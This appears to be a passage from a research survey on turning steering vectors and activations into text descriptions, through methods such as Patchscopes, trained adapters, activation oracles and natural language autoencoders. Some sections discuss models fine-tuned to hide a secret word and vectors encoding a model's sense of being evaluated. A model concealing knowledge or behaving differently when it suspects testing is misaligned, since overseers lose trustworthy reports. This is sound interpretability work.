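*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* uses a model with an encoder that turns an image into activations and a language model that writes about them. The researchers amplify one sparse autoencoder feature in the encoder while showing the model an empty image. They tell the model that the image highlights some element and have it complete a sentence that starts "The highlighted element in the image is a". The vector can affect the description only by changing what the language model receives as the picture, so the language model doesn't have to notice the intervention.

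When the researchers gave the same prompt and blank image without steering, the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 correctly described white space. The 27-billion-parameter version described a stylised bird in flight, with curved wings and a streamlined body. Larger language models described real features better, so the model that was best at describing them also invented a detailed answer when there was nothing to describe. Without this unsteered test, the researchers might have attributed the bird to a feature.

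They also steered with random directions of the same size and compared the descriptions with those for 1,000 real features. One score measures how strongly a feature responds to synthetic images made from its description, which makes it close to a round-trip test for images. It averaged 0.353 for the real features and 0.008 for the random directions. Descriptions based on the real images that most activate each feature scored 0.365, and combining the two methods raised the score to 0.518.

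### Using a contaminated description

Leakage undermines a claim about self-knowledge, but a round-trip test doesn't depend on how the describer found the words. Suppose a vector pushes a model to talk about the ocean, and the model says it is thinking about the ocean only because of that push. The answer still contains correct information about what the vector does, and "talk about the ocean" may work as a prompt.

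Leakage works best for vectors that favour particular words. A vector that shortens answers may produce a very short description that never mentions length. One that makes a model dishonest could make the description dishonest too. Steering can also change the form of a description without adding to its content. For example, a soft prompt for Spanish (a trained input that need not match any real words) yielded descriptions in Spanish.

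A contaminated description can also pass the round-trip test for the wrong reason. A strongly steered Qwen model called itself worthless, a fake and a fraud when Ferrara asked how it felt. If a researcher pasted that outburst into a prompt, an unsteered model might imitate its tone. This would show that some text can reproduce the vector's effect, but the text would be a sample of the behaviour, not a description of it. An unsteered model could rewrite the outburst as a plain instruction, such as "criticise yourself harshly", and the researcher could then test the sample and the instruction separately.

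The round-trip test also needs its own controls. The researcher should ask for descriptions with no vector and with random vectors, then try those as prompts too. If a control description, such as "apple" or a bird in flight, changes the unsteered model's behaviour as much as the real description does, the researcher has learned nothing about the vector from the real description. Collecting descriptions at several steering strengths also helps. The researcher can add the vector at just one position, such as a placeholder token in the prompt, so that it doesn't act directly on every word of the description.

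## Can a vector be placed in a prompt and read out as text?

A researcher can also treat a vector as an unfamiliar word. The researcher writes a prompt that asks what "X" means, replaces the model's activation at the X with the vector, and lets the model complete the explanation. The rest of the model runs as usual. The task is only to explain a term in the prompt, which language models do all the time, so the model doesn't have to detect anything unusual about its own state.

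### From activation to explanation

Two groups published versions of this method in 2024. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, gave the general form, which has four steps:

1. Run a model on some text, the source prompt, and record the activation h at one layer ℓ and one token position i.
2. Pass h through a mapping function f. The simplest choice leaves h unchanged, and another multiplies it by a number.
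3. Start running a model on a second text, the target prompt, which has a placeholder at position i*. An example is "Tell me facts about X".
4. At a chosen layer ℓ*, replace the placeholder's activation with f(h), then let the model carry on from there and write its answer.

In symbols, the replacement is:

h̄(ℓ*, i*) ← f(h(ℓ, i))

where h̄ stands for the activations in the run on the target prompt. Both runs can use the same model, or a larger model can explain a smaller one's activations. With a steering vector v, the first step is unnecessary, and the placeholder simply receives f(v).

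This technique was first used to find out what a model had computed at each layer. At the last word of "Alexander the Great", activations from early layers produced text about Great Britain, then about the Great Depression in later layers, and about Alexander himself only in layers after those.

In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a similar method using a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. They put five placeholders in a row in the prompt, replaced all five at layer 3, and wrote the start of the model's answer, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:".

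Ordinary steering adds αv to the activations at every token, often including the tokens of the answer. Here the vector replaces only the activation at the placeholder, and it affects later words only through attention to earlier positions. This makes the vector less able to force related words into the description, though it can still make them more likely.

The model can also add material of its own. Chen and colleagues give the example of an activation that yields "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation may contain only Mount Everest, with the rest following because that is how sentences about Mount Everest tend to go. They therefore score each word by how much the inserted activation raised its probability:

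score = P(word | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

Suppose "Everest" has a probability of 0.60 with the activation and 0.01 without it, while "attraction", after "popular tourist", has a probability of 0.70 either way. "Everest" then scores 0.59 and "attraction" scores 0. Anyone turning a readout into a prompt could use this score to decide which words to keep.

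### Why a steering vector is an awkward input

Both methods were designed for activations that a model had computed while processing text. A steering vector is usually a difference between averages of such activations. The subtraction removes whatever the two sets of examples have in common, which is a large part of a real activation. The model has never had to process the difference without that shared part.

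The output of one component inside a layer has the same problem, because the model computes it only to add it to the residual stream. *Superscopes* (Jacobi and Niv, 2025) found that such outputs almost never gave a sensible explanation when inserted without scaling. For example, one output at the word "Wales" gave the readout "Tesla, Car Company" without scaling and "Royalty Title of a Woman" when scaled up. The second readout fits what the component did, since the residual stream read as "British Princess" once the output had been added. Jacobi and Niv also warn that scaling a vector up too much distorts it.

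A steering vector has no natural size. Its length depends on how far apart the two sets of examples were, and the strength that works for steering needn't be the right one for a placeholder. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) inserted sparse autoencoder features into a small Gemma model at different scales, with the question "What is the meaning of the word 'X'?" At low scales, the model gave contradictory explanations, probably because the signal was too weak for it to detect. At high scales, it gave empty ones, with little more than the statement that X was a word or phrase with a specific meaning.

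Wrong explanations are fluent, so they are hard to recognise. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to code for handling events, such as a mouse click. When the feature's vector was inserted into the prompt at a scale of 1, the model described it as a small hill or mound of earth. At a scale of 2, the model described it as a device that detects an event and raises an alarm, and at 3, as a formal meeting.

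Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for a way to choose the scale without knowing the correct answer. One of their measures is whether a trace of the vector has reached the end of the prompt, where the model's answer begins. The other is the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer, which often dips near the best scale. They generated 32 explanations per feature and used both measures to pick three. Those three matched existing labels about as often as the full set did (54% against 51%).

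Many of the disagreements arose because the label was wrong. Kharlapenko and colleagues checked 100 of the disagreements by hand. When they accepted explanations that captured the general meaning, the inserted vector gave a correct explanation and the label was wrong in 33 cases, while the reverse was true in 9. Under a stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21. GPT-3.5 wrote the labels from only a few examples, so they were a weak baseline, but the result shows that the untrained method gets many features right.

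The method works less well when a direction has no meaning to explain. One feature responded only to words that begin with "Char", but nobody could have guessed that from the explanations, which included "a give or gift", apparently from "charity", and something "beautiful, pleasant, or charming". Asking the model to repeat X instead of defining it came closer. Many steering vectors change the form of an answer, by making it shorter or putting it in capitals, and asking for a definition may fail on them too. A round-trip test could instead ask the model what instruction X stands for.

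The third difficulty is that steering vectors usually come from the middle layers of a model, while the placeholder is near the start. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that intermediate layers organise information differently from the final layer, so reading one as if it were the other works poorly. Chen and colleagues suppose that the layers share a common representation, because every layer adds to the same running total. Pepper and colleagues' results favour the second view, at least for early insertion. They trained one small translator on features from all 32 layers of a Llama model, without labelling them by layer, and it did slightly better than 32 translators trained on one layer each.

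### Training a translator for the vector

Pepper and colleagues replace the hand-picked scale with a trained function, which they call an adapter. They insert the adapter's output in place of the placeholder's embedding, before the first layer, and have the model complete the sentence "The meaning of X is". They train the adapter to make the correct description more probable. The language model stays frozen, so the model that describes the vector is the same one the vector steers.

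The training data included sparse autoencoder features with existing labels and a second set of vectors closer to steering vectors. Each vector in the second set represented one of 49,637 Wikipedia topics. It was Llama-3.1-8B's activation on a request such as "Tell me about factorials", minus the average activation over all topics. Each topic came with up to 20 descriptions written by a Claude model.

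The adapters had between zero and nearly 17 million trained parameters. The table gives the loss on vectors held out from training. A lower loss is better and means the model assigned a higher probability to the correct description.

| Adapter | Formula | Trained numbers | Loss on autoencoder features | Loss on topic vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | 0 | 4.83 | 3.86 |
| Scale | αh | 1 | 4.54 | 3.52 |
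| Scale and bias | αh + b | 4,097 | 1.79 | 1.37 |
| Scale, bias and a rank-64 matrix | αh + UVᵀh + b | 528,000 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| Full matrix and bias | Wh + b | 16.8 million | 1.74 | 1.16 |

The bias b is a fixed vector that the adapter adds to every input. U and V are narrow matrices that can adjust only a limited number of directions, while the full matrix W can change every direction independently.

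Pepper and colleagues checked the descriptions by using a separate model to find which of the roughly 50,000 topics each one resembled most. The correct topic came first for 93.7% of the vectors with the trained full-matrix adapter, compared with 1.3% without training. Both figures are based on the best of six descriptions made at different scales, so achieving them in practice would require a way to tell which description is best. With a single description at a fixed scale, the correct topic came first for 82.9% of the vectors with the trained adapter and 0.04% without training.

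The descriptions can use words that aren't in the text behind the vector. Pepper and colleagues built a vector from a request about "propagating gradients back through a neural network", which wasn't in the training data. They sampled five descriptions, and all five used the term "backpropagation" or referred to it by its technical category.

For autoencoder features, the model wrote short conversations that fitted a description, and the test counted how many of them activated the feature. On Llama-3.3-70B, 69.7% did with the adapter's descriptions and 50.0% with the labels it was trained on. An adapter can be more accurate than its training labels for the same reason that a line fitted through noisy points can be more accurate than any one point. But some of the 20-point lead came from choosing among six descriptions. When the choice was among the original label and five paraphrases of it,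 the labels reached 60.4%. On Gemma-2-9B, the best adapter (38.9%) only matched the paraphrased labels (39.1%).

This score resembles a round-trip test because it is based on what a description produces rather than how it reads. But it measures whether the resulting text triggers the feature, while a steering vector's description has to reproduce the vector's effect on answers.

Vague descriptions that pass other tests can also fail this one. Pepper and colleagues compared it with a test in which a judge uses the description to pick out the texts that activate the feature. For one feature, "Formal or polite language, especially in requests or expressions of gratitude" did well with the judge, but no conversation written from it activated the feature. A description about condescending, or stooping to someone's level, failed with the judge, but every conversation written from it activated the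 feature. The disagreement between the two tests on this feature was among the most extreme for the 1,000 features tested. In most of the extreme cases, the description that worked for writing came from a larger scale and was more specific. A description meant for use as a prompt should therefore be chosen by what it produces. Its final score then has to come from new questions, because reusing the ones that guided the choice would inflate the score.

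### A bias that knows nothing about the vector

Adding the bias accounted for about 85% of the total improvement in loss on the autoencoder features and, going by the figures in the table, about 80% on the topic vectors. But the bias is the same for every vector, so it can't contain information about any particular one.

Much of what makes a correct description probable does not depend on the particular vector. A model given a strange embedding might define a word, complain about a typing error or start a story. The adapter's bias determines what kind of text it writes. To isolate the bias's effect, Pepper and colleagues gave their adapters a vector of zeros, so that only the bias reached the model. An adapter trained on autoencoder labels produced "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives". The one trained on Wikipedia topics in Llama-3.1-8B described the Russian composer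 who wrote *Eugene Onegin*, and another, in a Qwen model, described an outbreak of Ebola in 1976. These are as specific as real descriptions. Similarly, in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, one model described a bird in flight when given a blank image without steering.

To separate form from content, Pepper and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they converted every training label to capitals and trained a new adapter. At a scale of 0.5, all of its descriptions were in capitals, but only 13% of the conversations written from them activated the right feature. At 2.1, 80% of the descriptions were still in capitals and the success rate peaked at 43%. At 5.5, almost none were in capitals and the success rate had fallen to 25%. As the scale increased, the description of the event-handling feature changed from "THE ASSISTANT IS EXPLAINING HOW TO USE A NEW CONCEPT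 OR FEATURE" to an accurate one about callbacks, and then to a remark about the preposition "on". With a trained adapter, then, descriptions are generic when the scale is too small and nonsensical when it is too large. Kharlapenko and colleagues instead saw generic text at large scales, but their method had no trained default to produce when the vector was weak.

With only a scale and a bias, the correct topic came first 79% of the time. If the descriptions came from the bias alone, every topic vector would get the same one, and the correct topic would come first about once in 50,000 tries. So the 85% figure doesn't mean that 85% of a description is made up. The vectors most likely contained the information already, and the model needed the bias to put it into words. A failed readout from an untrained method is therefore very weak evidence that a vector can't be described.

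An adapter that ignored its input could still learn to write convincing labels, so a low loss or a description in the right style is weak evidence that the adapter has read the vector.

### Vectors unlike the training data

The full matrix gave the best results on topic vectors but overfitted badly on autoencoder features. Its loss was 0.64 on the features it had trained on and 1.74 on new ones, so it had in effect memorised a lookup table. Pepper and colleagues attribute the difference to how the vectors are distributed. More than 90% of the variation among topic vectors lies in about 200 dimensions, which left the matrix little room to memorise individual vectors, while autoencoder features spread across nearly all 4,096 dimensions. The number of labels per vector wasn't the cause, since the matrix still overfitted with six labels per feature and didn't with one label per topic.

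Adapters also transferred poorly from one kind of vector to the other. The full-matrix adapter trained on topics scored 22% on a set of autoencoder features, which was worse than using no adapter (30%). The simpler adapter, with only a scale and a bias, reached 39%. No adapter trained on features identified more than 9% of topics.

Describing a vector for one person's writing style would require the adapter to generalize further beyond its training data. Every vector in that data came with a description, and the topic vectors differ in subject rather than style. A good readout would still be useful because the round-trip test can confirm it, but a bad one might only show that the adapter had never learned to read that kind of vector. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) likewise finds that models don't always have the ability to read inserted vectors to begin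 with, and that a small amount of fine-tuning clearly improves on insertion without training.

### When a familiar answer wins

A model may give its usual answer even when a vector contains the right information. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models read sentences such as "Here is a purple broccoli", took the activations at "broccoli", and inserted them into the question "The color of X is green or purple?" The activations contained the information that the broccoli was purple, but the models still tended to answer "green".

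They compared objects for which a model strongly preferred one colour with objects for which it had no such preference. On average across four models, the inserted activation produced the stated colour 18.8 percentage points less often when the model had a strong preference. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the more often an object appeared in ordinary text with its usual colour relative to its second most common colour, the more likely the model was to have a preference.

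A steering vector for an unusual version of a common behaviour could have the same problem. If a vector produces politeness with a faint threat in it, the readout may well be "be polite". That description would be fluent and close to correct, but it would leave out the threat, which was the reason for wanting a vector.

Gong and colleagues correct for this by asking the same question with the plain word in place of the activation. The model's scores for each possible next word then reflect only its habits, and they subtract a multiple of those scores from the scores it gives with the activation:

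corrected score = (1 + α) × score with activation − α × score without it

Here α sets the size of the correction. Suppose α = 1, and "green" scores 5 and "purple" scores 4 with the activation, but they score 6 and 2 when the question is asked without it. The corrected scores are 4 for "green" and 6 for "purple", so the answer changes from "green" to "purple". The method improved results by up to 33% in relative terms.

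A steering vector has no plain word to compare it with, so a researcher would need a substitute, such as an average embedding. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried something similar with autoencoder features, and it made no significant difference.

### Checking that the readout depends on the vector

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, avoid relying on the model's fluency by separating the search for a description from testing whether it fits. Their method, Concept Lens, first collects candidates. For a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, a simpler tool that reads single tokens from an activation finds "black", and the model extends this to "black hole" and other phrases. The method then has the model read each candidate in a fixed passage, builds a vector from the resulting activations, and scores the candidate by how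 closely that vector matches the activation under study, regardless of how likely the model would be to write the phrase.

They tested whether the choice depended on the activation by swapping it. They took pairs of prompts that called for different concepts, pooled the candidates from both, and kept everything fixed except the activation. With the right activation, the correct concept ranked among the top ten of at most 50 candidates in 61% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. With the other prompt's activation, that fell to between 1% and 11%. The correct concept rarely ranked first even with the right activation (5% to 13%), so the scores are more useful for ruling out descriptions than for choosing one.

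Concept Lens also depends heavily on the source prompt for its candidates. When the model proposed concepts from the prompt alone, without the clue from the activation, its list still included the correct one in 43% to 71% of cases. A steering vector averaged over hundreds of texts has no single source prompt, so its candidates would have to come from elsewhere, such as a judge comparing steered and unsteered answers.

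The swap is easy to apply to steering vectors. A researcher could read out 50 vectors with the same prompt and settings, use each description as a prompt, and check whether it reproduces its own vector's behaviour better than the other 49 descriptions do. A reader that gives every vector the same plausible description would fail. So would one that describes a polite-threat vector as merely polite, provided the 50 include an ordinary politeness vector.

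## Do models trained to read activations describe steering vectors better?

Pepper and colleagues trained a small adapter and left the model frozen. Two other designs train the describer itself. An activation oracle answers a researcher's questions about a vector, while a natural language autoencoder writes a description without being asked a question. Researchers built both to interpret ordinary activations, so their ability to describe steering vectors needs to be tested separately.

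### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of the model they want to study. They give the copy a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", in which each question mark after the layer number is a placeholder for one activation from the original model. After the copy's second layer, they add the activations to the placeholders:

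h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder, v is the inserted vector, and ‖ ‖ means length. Dividing v by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes the added vector as long as h. Suppose h is (6, 8), which has length 10, and v is (0, 2). The formula stretches v to (0, 10), so h′ is (6, 18). If v were (0, 40), the result would be the same.

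This removes the search for a good scale, which makes untrained readouts awkward to use. But the oracle loses information about strength. If two vectors point the same way, it receives the same input from both, even if one makes a model slightly cheerful and the other makes it manic. A researcher who wants to use the answer as a prompt would have to work out separately whether to write "slightly" or "extremely".

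The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the original model holds a conversation under an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations. In the second, the oracle answers yes-or-no questions made from seven classification datasets, such as whether a statement is true. In the third, it predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the activations, which requires no labels and so works with any text. The first kind is the closest to describing a steering vector, but every behaviour in it began as a written instruction.

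Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on differences between activations, though they had never trained them on any. They fine-tuned each of two models separately on risky financial advice, dangerous sports and bad medical advice, which produced six altered models. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's on the same harmless prompt, inserted the difference, and asked the oracle, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An AI agent then used the answers to guess what the training had been about. Its guesses averaged 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the subject. The method of Minder and colleagues, which includes steering the model with the difference, scored about the same but needed around 100 trial runs to tune the steering strength.

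An oracle's wrong answers look just like its right ones. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested whether anything distinguishes them. Four oracles had to name a secret word from the activations of models fine-tuned to hint at the word without ever saying it. The oracles were also asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, but the ratings didn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong.

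Torrielli and colleagues got a much better measure of confidence by asking the same question twenty times and using the share of responses that gave the most common answer. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher share than a randomly chosen wrong one 72% to 89% of the time, depending on the oracle.

The oracles could also identify the secret word more often than their free-text answers showed. In free text they named it 22% to 43% of the time. When Torrielli and colleagues had them score each of the 20 possible words, the highest-scoring word was correct 53% to 65% of the time. Most of the free-text errors were generic words such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the right answer. Someone describing a steering vector could also have an oracle score a list of candidates, perhaps descriptions that a judge proposed after reading steered outputs. The oracle will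 rank one description highest even if all are wrong, so that description still has to pass a round-trip test.

### Natural language autoencoders

A question can give away part of its answer. If a researcher asks whether a vector makes the model sarcastic, a plausible "yes" may owe more to the question than to the vector. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, avoids this by training a model to describe an activation so fully that a second model can rebuild it from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train both models together:

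1. Run the original model on ordinary text and record the activation h at one layer and token.
2. Insert h in place of a placeholder's embedding in a fixed prompt. The verbalizer, a copy of the original model, writes a description z.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, a copy that ends at the layer h came from. A trained linear map turns its last activation into a guess, ĥ.
4. Give the verbalizer the reward r = −‖h − ĥ‖², which is higher the closer the guess is.

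Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer to write descriptions that earn a high reward. The reconstructor learns to predict h from z by ordinary regression. No human or model judges whether the description is true.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) express the reward in terms of the angle θ between the two vectors. If both are first scaled to a standard length, the reward is −2(1 − cos θ). It is 0 when they point the same way, −2 when they are at right angles and −4 when they are opposite. Like an oracle, this kind of NLA ignores the vectors' length and uses only their direction.

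Training fails if the verbalizer and reconstructor start as untrained copies, because the verbalizer has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of an embedding and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore fine-tune both first, as a warm start. A Claude model summarises many snippets of text, and the verbalizer is trained to produce each summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, while the reconstructor is trained to produce that activation from the summary. During the later reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the summaries.

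They measure success by the fraction of variance explained. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation. The score is 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

An NLA therefore learns to describe a piece of text and what may come next in it. Someone testing a steering vector instead wants a description of how the vector changes a model's answers.

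### Reading a steered activation

A researcher can insert a steering vector directly into a trained reader, or steer the original model and have the reader describe the resulting activations. These activations still contain everything that ordinary activations have in common, so they are closer than the vector itself to the reader's training data.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built steering vectors for 58 concepts, each from 64 pairs of contrasting passages, and added them at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B while the model processed 48 web documents. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) then described the activations, and a judge checked whether the description mentioned the concept or drifted towards it. Bazzani and Mossing left out xylophones because the xylophone vector didn't make the model talk about them.

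Bazzani and Mossing trained the NLA on layer 24, but it named the injected concept more reliably from activations at layer 12 or 18. A version that read 28 layers at once was also more sensitive to the vectors, which they consider unsurprising because they injected the vectors early. Reading near the layer where the vector is injected is therefore worth trying, even with a reader trained on another layer.

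Bazzani and Mossing also varied the strength, but their main scores come from adding a vector as long as a typical activation. This is a large change, and good results at that strength may not hold for a vector that changes behaviour gently.

The NLA became better at naming injected concepts for most of its 500 training steps. A short final phase that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made its descriptions more accurate but made it worse at detecting injected concepts. The judge in that phase compared the descriptions with the text, and injected concepts are by design absent from the text, so this phase may have trained the verbalizer to keep to what the text visibly contains.

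Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a less tangible concept at a lower strength. They built steering vectors from the difference between a prompt stating that Claude Opus 4.6 was being tested and a matched prompt that didn't, then added them at every layer at a tenth of the typical activation length. In all six sets of test questions, the NLA's descriptions mentioned an evaluation more often when they added the vectors and less often when they subtracted them. This held even where the model's own answers never mentioned being tested, so a judge looking for such mentions in the answers would have found none.

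### Reading the vector itself

Blasi Núñez and colleagues inserted vectors directly into an NLA and asked it to describe them. They first tested word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", using activations to compute king − man + woman. When the activations came from the words' own positions, 80% to 87% of descriptions across four models contained the fourth word, "queen" in this example. The subtracted word almost never appeared. Association with the third word alone does not explain these results, because in cases where descriptions of that word never mentioned the answer, 77% to 82% of descriptions of the combined vector still did.

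This is good evidence that an NLA responds to both addition and subtraction, but the combined vector is an easier input than a steering vector. Adding two activations and subtracting a third leaves one full copy of whatever all activations share, and a steering vector lacks that shared component.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then tested true differences between activations, using models fine-tuned to hide a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had the NLA describe the result. At the best token positions, which were in the fixed opening of the prompt before the user's message, the NLA recovered the word for most of the 20 models in each family. Positions within the message mostly gave hit rates below 30%. As a check, the researchers counted how often each secret word appeared in descriptions of the other models. "Book" and, to a lesser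 extent, "song" appeared throughout those descriptions, so recovering either word was only weak evidence that the method worked.

These models had learned a word and had also learned to conceal it. Descriptions from positions that revealed the word tended not to mention the concealment. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest that the descriptions are short and so may not have room for both. Descriptions of a steering vector with several effects could leave some out for the same reason.

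Training on differences improved the recovery of secret words. After Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B a bonus for naming the right word, the share of its descriptions that named the word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% on models it hadn't trained on. For a Gemma model, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The Qwen descriptions also used fewer words about hints and secrets, by an average of 9 percentage points, while the Gemma descriptions used more. A reader rewarded for naming a target may learn to do so at the expense of describing the behaviour, which a round-trip test needs.

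The same researchers compared both kinds of trained reader with Minder and colleagues' method on three Qwen models, each trained on one of the same three kinds of bad advice. The grades run from 1 to 5.

| Evidence given to the agent | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues' method, including steered answers | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| Up to five prompts to each model, no activations | 1.80 |

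The trained readers did better than a few ordinary prompts, but not better than a method that included observing the vector's effect on the output. The NLA's descriptions tended to open with a genre, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mention financial advice only in passing. The agent took the recurring genre labels as the main finding. Three models are too few for a firm ranking, but these results give no reason to replace output comparison with a trained reader. Both methods could supply candidates for the round-trip test.

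### What a reader leaves out

A model trained to read activations can sometimes bring out information that the original model has but can't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. They gave it either the text or an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations on that text. For almost all 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

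Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than either using only the text, so a capable enough reader could detect the attributes without seeing activations. Similarly, if a steered model fails to describe its steering vector, we might need a better judge of its outputs rather than access to its activations.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest several possible reasons why a description might lack useful information. One is that the activation doesn't contain that information. Descriptions of bloggers' ages stopped improving early in training no matter how the researchers changed the NLA, and age was harder to judge than the other two attributes even for Opus 4.8.

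Another possibility is that the activation contains the information, but the NLA gets little reward for reporting it. Descriptions became less informative about a book's period as training continued, even while reconstruction improved. The NLA has limited room in its description, so details that help rebuild the vector can displace details that a person would rather know.

Or the reward may favour reporting the information, but the NLA hasn't learned to do so yet. Bazzani and Mossing put injected concepts in this group because scores on them were still rising late in training.

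### Why good reconstruction isn't a behavioural round trip

An NLA sounds like the round-trip test because it turns a vector into text and back into a vector, but the second half works differently. The NLA's reconstructor has trained on a great many of the verbalizer's descriptions and has to produce a matching activation. In the behavioural test, an ordinary model reads the description as an instruction and has to produce matching answers.

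A description can succeed at one task and fail at the other. NLA descriptions often quote the last token of the text, which helps locate the activation but would be useless as an instruction. "Answer like a disappointed butler" might reproduce a vector's behaviour very well, even if a reconstructor trained on web page summaries mapped it to a completely different vector.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general argument that a false claim can be rewarded as highly as a true one, because the reward depends on how close the reconstructed vector is to the original. They imagine a description stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it reflects the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting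 the claim about bad news doesn't lower the reward. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, lowers the reward only to the extent that the new words move the reconstructed vector.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide some contrary evidence. Deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so truth matters on average. But deleting false claims related to the text also hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that we should expect this pattern if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the text, since true claims are usually the closest. All the deleted claims were about the text, and nobody has run the same test on claims about what an activation does.

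The warm start also has a lasting effect on whether descriptions are true. Two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B both reconstructed well, although one began with deliberately false summaries and the other with honest ones. The first explained 0.68 of the variance and the second 0.70. Very few of either NLA's claims about the text were plausible, but the share was lower after the false start (0.7%) than after the honest one (7.6%).

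The reconstructor evidently relies on what the descriptions mean, not on a secret code in their wording. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse. But a description can mean enough to identify the right region of activation space without accurately describing the vector's effect.

### From edited text to a steering vector

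The reconstructor can also be used to test whether a description written in words leads to the right behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the NLA to describe an activation from Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of a line of verse. The description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced every reference to rabbits with one to mice, reconstructed an activation from each version, and subtracted the original reconstruction from the edited one. Adding the difference at that one token changed the rhyme in about half of their attempts, usually to "mouse" or "house".

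Since the edit contained the word "mouse", the vector might only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when a user asked for an odd number, the model nearly always gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions to state that even numbers were penalised. The resulting vector increased odd answers more than a random vector did. The edit didn't mention the answer it produced, so the description must have tracked something that influenced the choice. Šekrst and Geld add that this needn't be a belief about rewards, because a representation of the instructions could respond in the same way.

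Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used edited descriptions to build a vector that works on new questions. The aim was to stop a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, from checking its work so often. Vitenko took one solution to a mathematics problem, found 35 places where the model was about to write something like "Wait", and had an NLA describe the activation at each. The last paragraph of each description predicted what would come next. Vitenko replaced it with a sentence predicting that the solution would simply continue. If R is the reconstructor, eᵢ the original description and eᵢ′ the edited one, each edit gives a difference:

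δᵢ = R(eᵢ′) − R(eᵢ)

Vitenko scaled every δᵢ to length 1, averaged them, and scaled the average to length 1 to get the steering vector.

Before averaging, Vitenko tested whether single edits had the effects described in words, including one expected to produce a check instead of a continuation. The table gives the share of cases in which the model's next paragraph began with doubt.

| Added at the paragraph break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a "Wait" paragraph |
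|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit pushed the model in the direction its words described wherever the model could still shift that way. The strength was kept low because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt.

Adding the averaged vector at paragraph breaks shortened answers to 1,319 school mathematics questions by 45.8%, and accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. Random vectors of the same strength didn't shorten answers. On 997 of these questions, the averaged vector shortened answers by 42.9%, compared with 26.8% for a difference-in-means vector built from 297 solutions, though Vitenko had tuned the two separately. An edited sentence and a reconstructor can therefore produce a more effective vector than examples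 do.

A plain prompt telling the model to "Solve concisely" and avoid repetition came fairly close, saving 34.9% with almost no loss of accuracy. On a set of 322 questions that included every one the model had failed in earlier tests, the prompt was 2.8 points more accurate than the vector.

Words and effects were also less closely linked than the table suggests. When Vitenko averaged the edits that predicted doubt into one vector, it lengthened answers but didn't clearly add doubt. Reversing the successful vector did add doubt, nearly doubling the number of doubtful paragraphs at the lowest strength tested. Five paraphrases of the successful sentence gave vectors with an average cosine similarity of only 0.754, so sentences with much the same meaning produced noticeably different directions.

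Vitenko didn't test whether the NLA's descriptions were needed. The reconstructor might produce a similar vector from two handwritten sentences, one about checking and one about continuing. VERS is therefore evidence that a reconstructor can turn words into a direction with a suitable effect, but much weaker evidence that the verbalizer's words accurately described the activation.

### Vectors made to satisfy an oracle

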